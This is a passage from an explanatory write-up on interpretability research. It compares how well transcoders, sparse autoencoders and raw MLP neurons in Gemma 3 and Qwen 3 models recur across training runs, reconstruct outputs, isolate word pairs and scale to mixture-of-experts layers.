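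Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on the detection test. Its nearest partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A latent that is easy to interpret may therefore not appear in another training run.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained two SAEs on the MLP output of their Gemma layer, matching one of their transcoder pairs in size and number of active latents. Only 4.8% of the SAE latents recurred, compared with about 8% for the transcoders. Copies again recurred much more often (83%) than the other latents (1.2%). The researchers used a looser definition of a copy here because both vectors of an SAE latent relate to the MLP's output. So the instability comes from learning sparse dictionaries in general, and fitting the dictionary to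 a computation doesn't remove it.

Latents can also fail to recur even if both dictionaries describe the same structure. Suppose one dictionary covers a plane with three evenly spaced directions, and another covers the same plane with those directions rotated by 60 degrees. The highest similarity between a direction in one dictionary and a direction in the other is 0.5, so none of them recurs.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in SAEs. The unstable latents were concentrated in low-dimensional regions that recurred across training runs, which suggests that training often finds the same region but divides it differently. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Dooms and colleagues found a similar contrast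 in bilinear autoencoders between latents and the spaces they cover. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether the regions covered by their unstable latents recur.

### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

In whole-model replacement, neurons and transcoders each do better on one measure. Keeping only the most active neurons in every MLP works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, this changed the model's predictions a lot and reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than always guessing their average, probably because that model has a normalisation step after each MLP.

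Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected for this by training a linear map for each layer. If $y$ is the output from the top neurons, the corrected output is

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y+b$$

This keeps the same neurons active but gives each one a new output vector, $W_{\text{recon}}$ times the original. With the correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a much higher FVU. Adding a skip path and extra output vectors for individual neurons lowered FVU but did not improve KL divergence further.

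So the transcoders reproduce more of the output overall than the neurons do, but less of what affects the next token. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence and the researchers describe no such training for the transcoders. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment, this kind of training lowered the KL divergence of skip transcoders too. Giving both methods the same training would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons themselves. Still, the result shows that a small correction can turn neurons into a good replacement, so they are a necessary baseline.

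### What transcoders separate and neurons mix

The clearest advantage of transcoders is in detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs in the first six layers of two models. For each pair, they chose the neuron or latent that best distinguished the pair from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair.

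| Model and units | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, public transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |

A classifier that combined eight Gemma neurons distinguished the word pairs almost perfectly, but no single neuron was dedicated to a pair, as we would expect if the model stores word pairs in superposition. Training a transcoder doesn't automatically produce dedicated latents either. The two Qwen transcoders detected the pairs about equally well, but only one often had latents that were most active on them.

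This ability to isolate specific concepts didn't help on broader classification. In every model tested, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best single latent across 113 tasks, such as detecting sentiment or programming languages. A unit can score well on these tasks by correlating with the concept, even if it also responds to other things.

Neurons are easiest to interpret at their strongest activations. In one test, a language model was given examples for two units and had to match a new example to the right one. It was about equally accurate for neurons and latents when given only the top examples, but its accuracy fell more for neurons when the examples covered the whole range of activations.

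A latent can separate meanings that neurons mix. For example, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" partly through three neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-looking words such as "ted" and "red". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest examples contained only "red". The decoder vector of one such latent had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, and 0.73 with the output vector of its closest neuron. In the public Gemma transcoder, however, the relevant latents were copies of the three neurons, and the copy of the "red" and "transparent" neuron mixed the same two meanings.

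More generally, latents often seem to divide a neuron's activations into narrower groups. The researchers tried a transcoder in which each latent belongs to one neuron and can be active only when that neuron is among the most active. This restriction raised the FVU only from 0.195 to 0.221. So a transcoder can get most of its accuracy by refining neurons, and latents that do this may be useful even when they don't meet the criterion for a copy. It is unclear whether these groups function as separate features in the model.

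### Where the comparison is weakest

Copies are much less common in early layers. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the late-layer latents for all but one of the transcoders tested, but no more than a third in the early layers. Early layers also handle word pairs, so transcoders may add the most where neurons are hardest to interpret.

A dictionary may capture what a neuron does even if none of its features match the neuron's weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated MLP to imitate another with the same architecture. The imitation explained about 98% of the variance, but only 73% of the original neurons had a match at the 0.7 threshold. In an imitation a quarter as wide, 9% of the original neurons had a match by a looser standard. Another 7% had no match, but combinations of other neurons preserved much of their effect on the output.

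For CLTs, the evidence comes from only two models. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a tentative sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but features in cross-layer superposition would produce the same pattern.

Nearly all the measurements are from dense models, in which every token uses every neuron, but many recent open models use a mixture of experts. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons across its experts, about half the number of latents in a typical transcoder. A transcoder of that size could in principle copy most of these neurons, but the one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained represented only 26% of them. They recommend at least four times as many latents as neurons, which is more than half a million latents for this layer, and in practice they advise against using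 transcoders on mixture-of-experts models at all.
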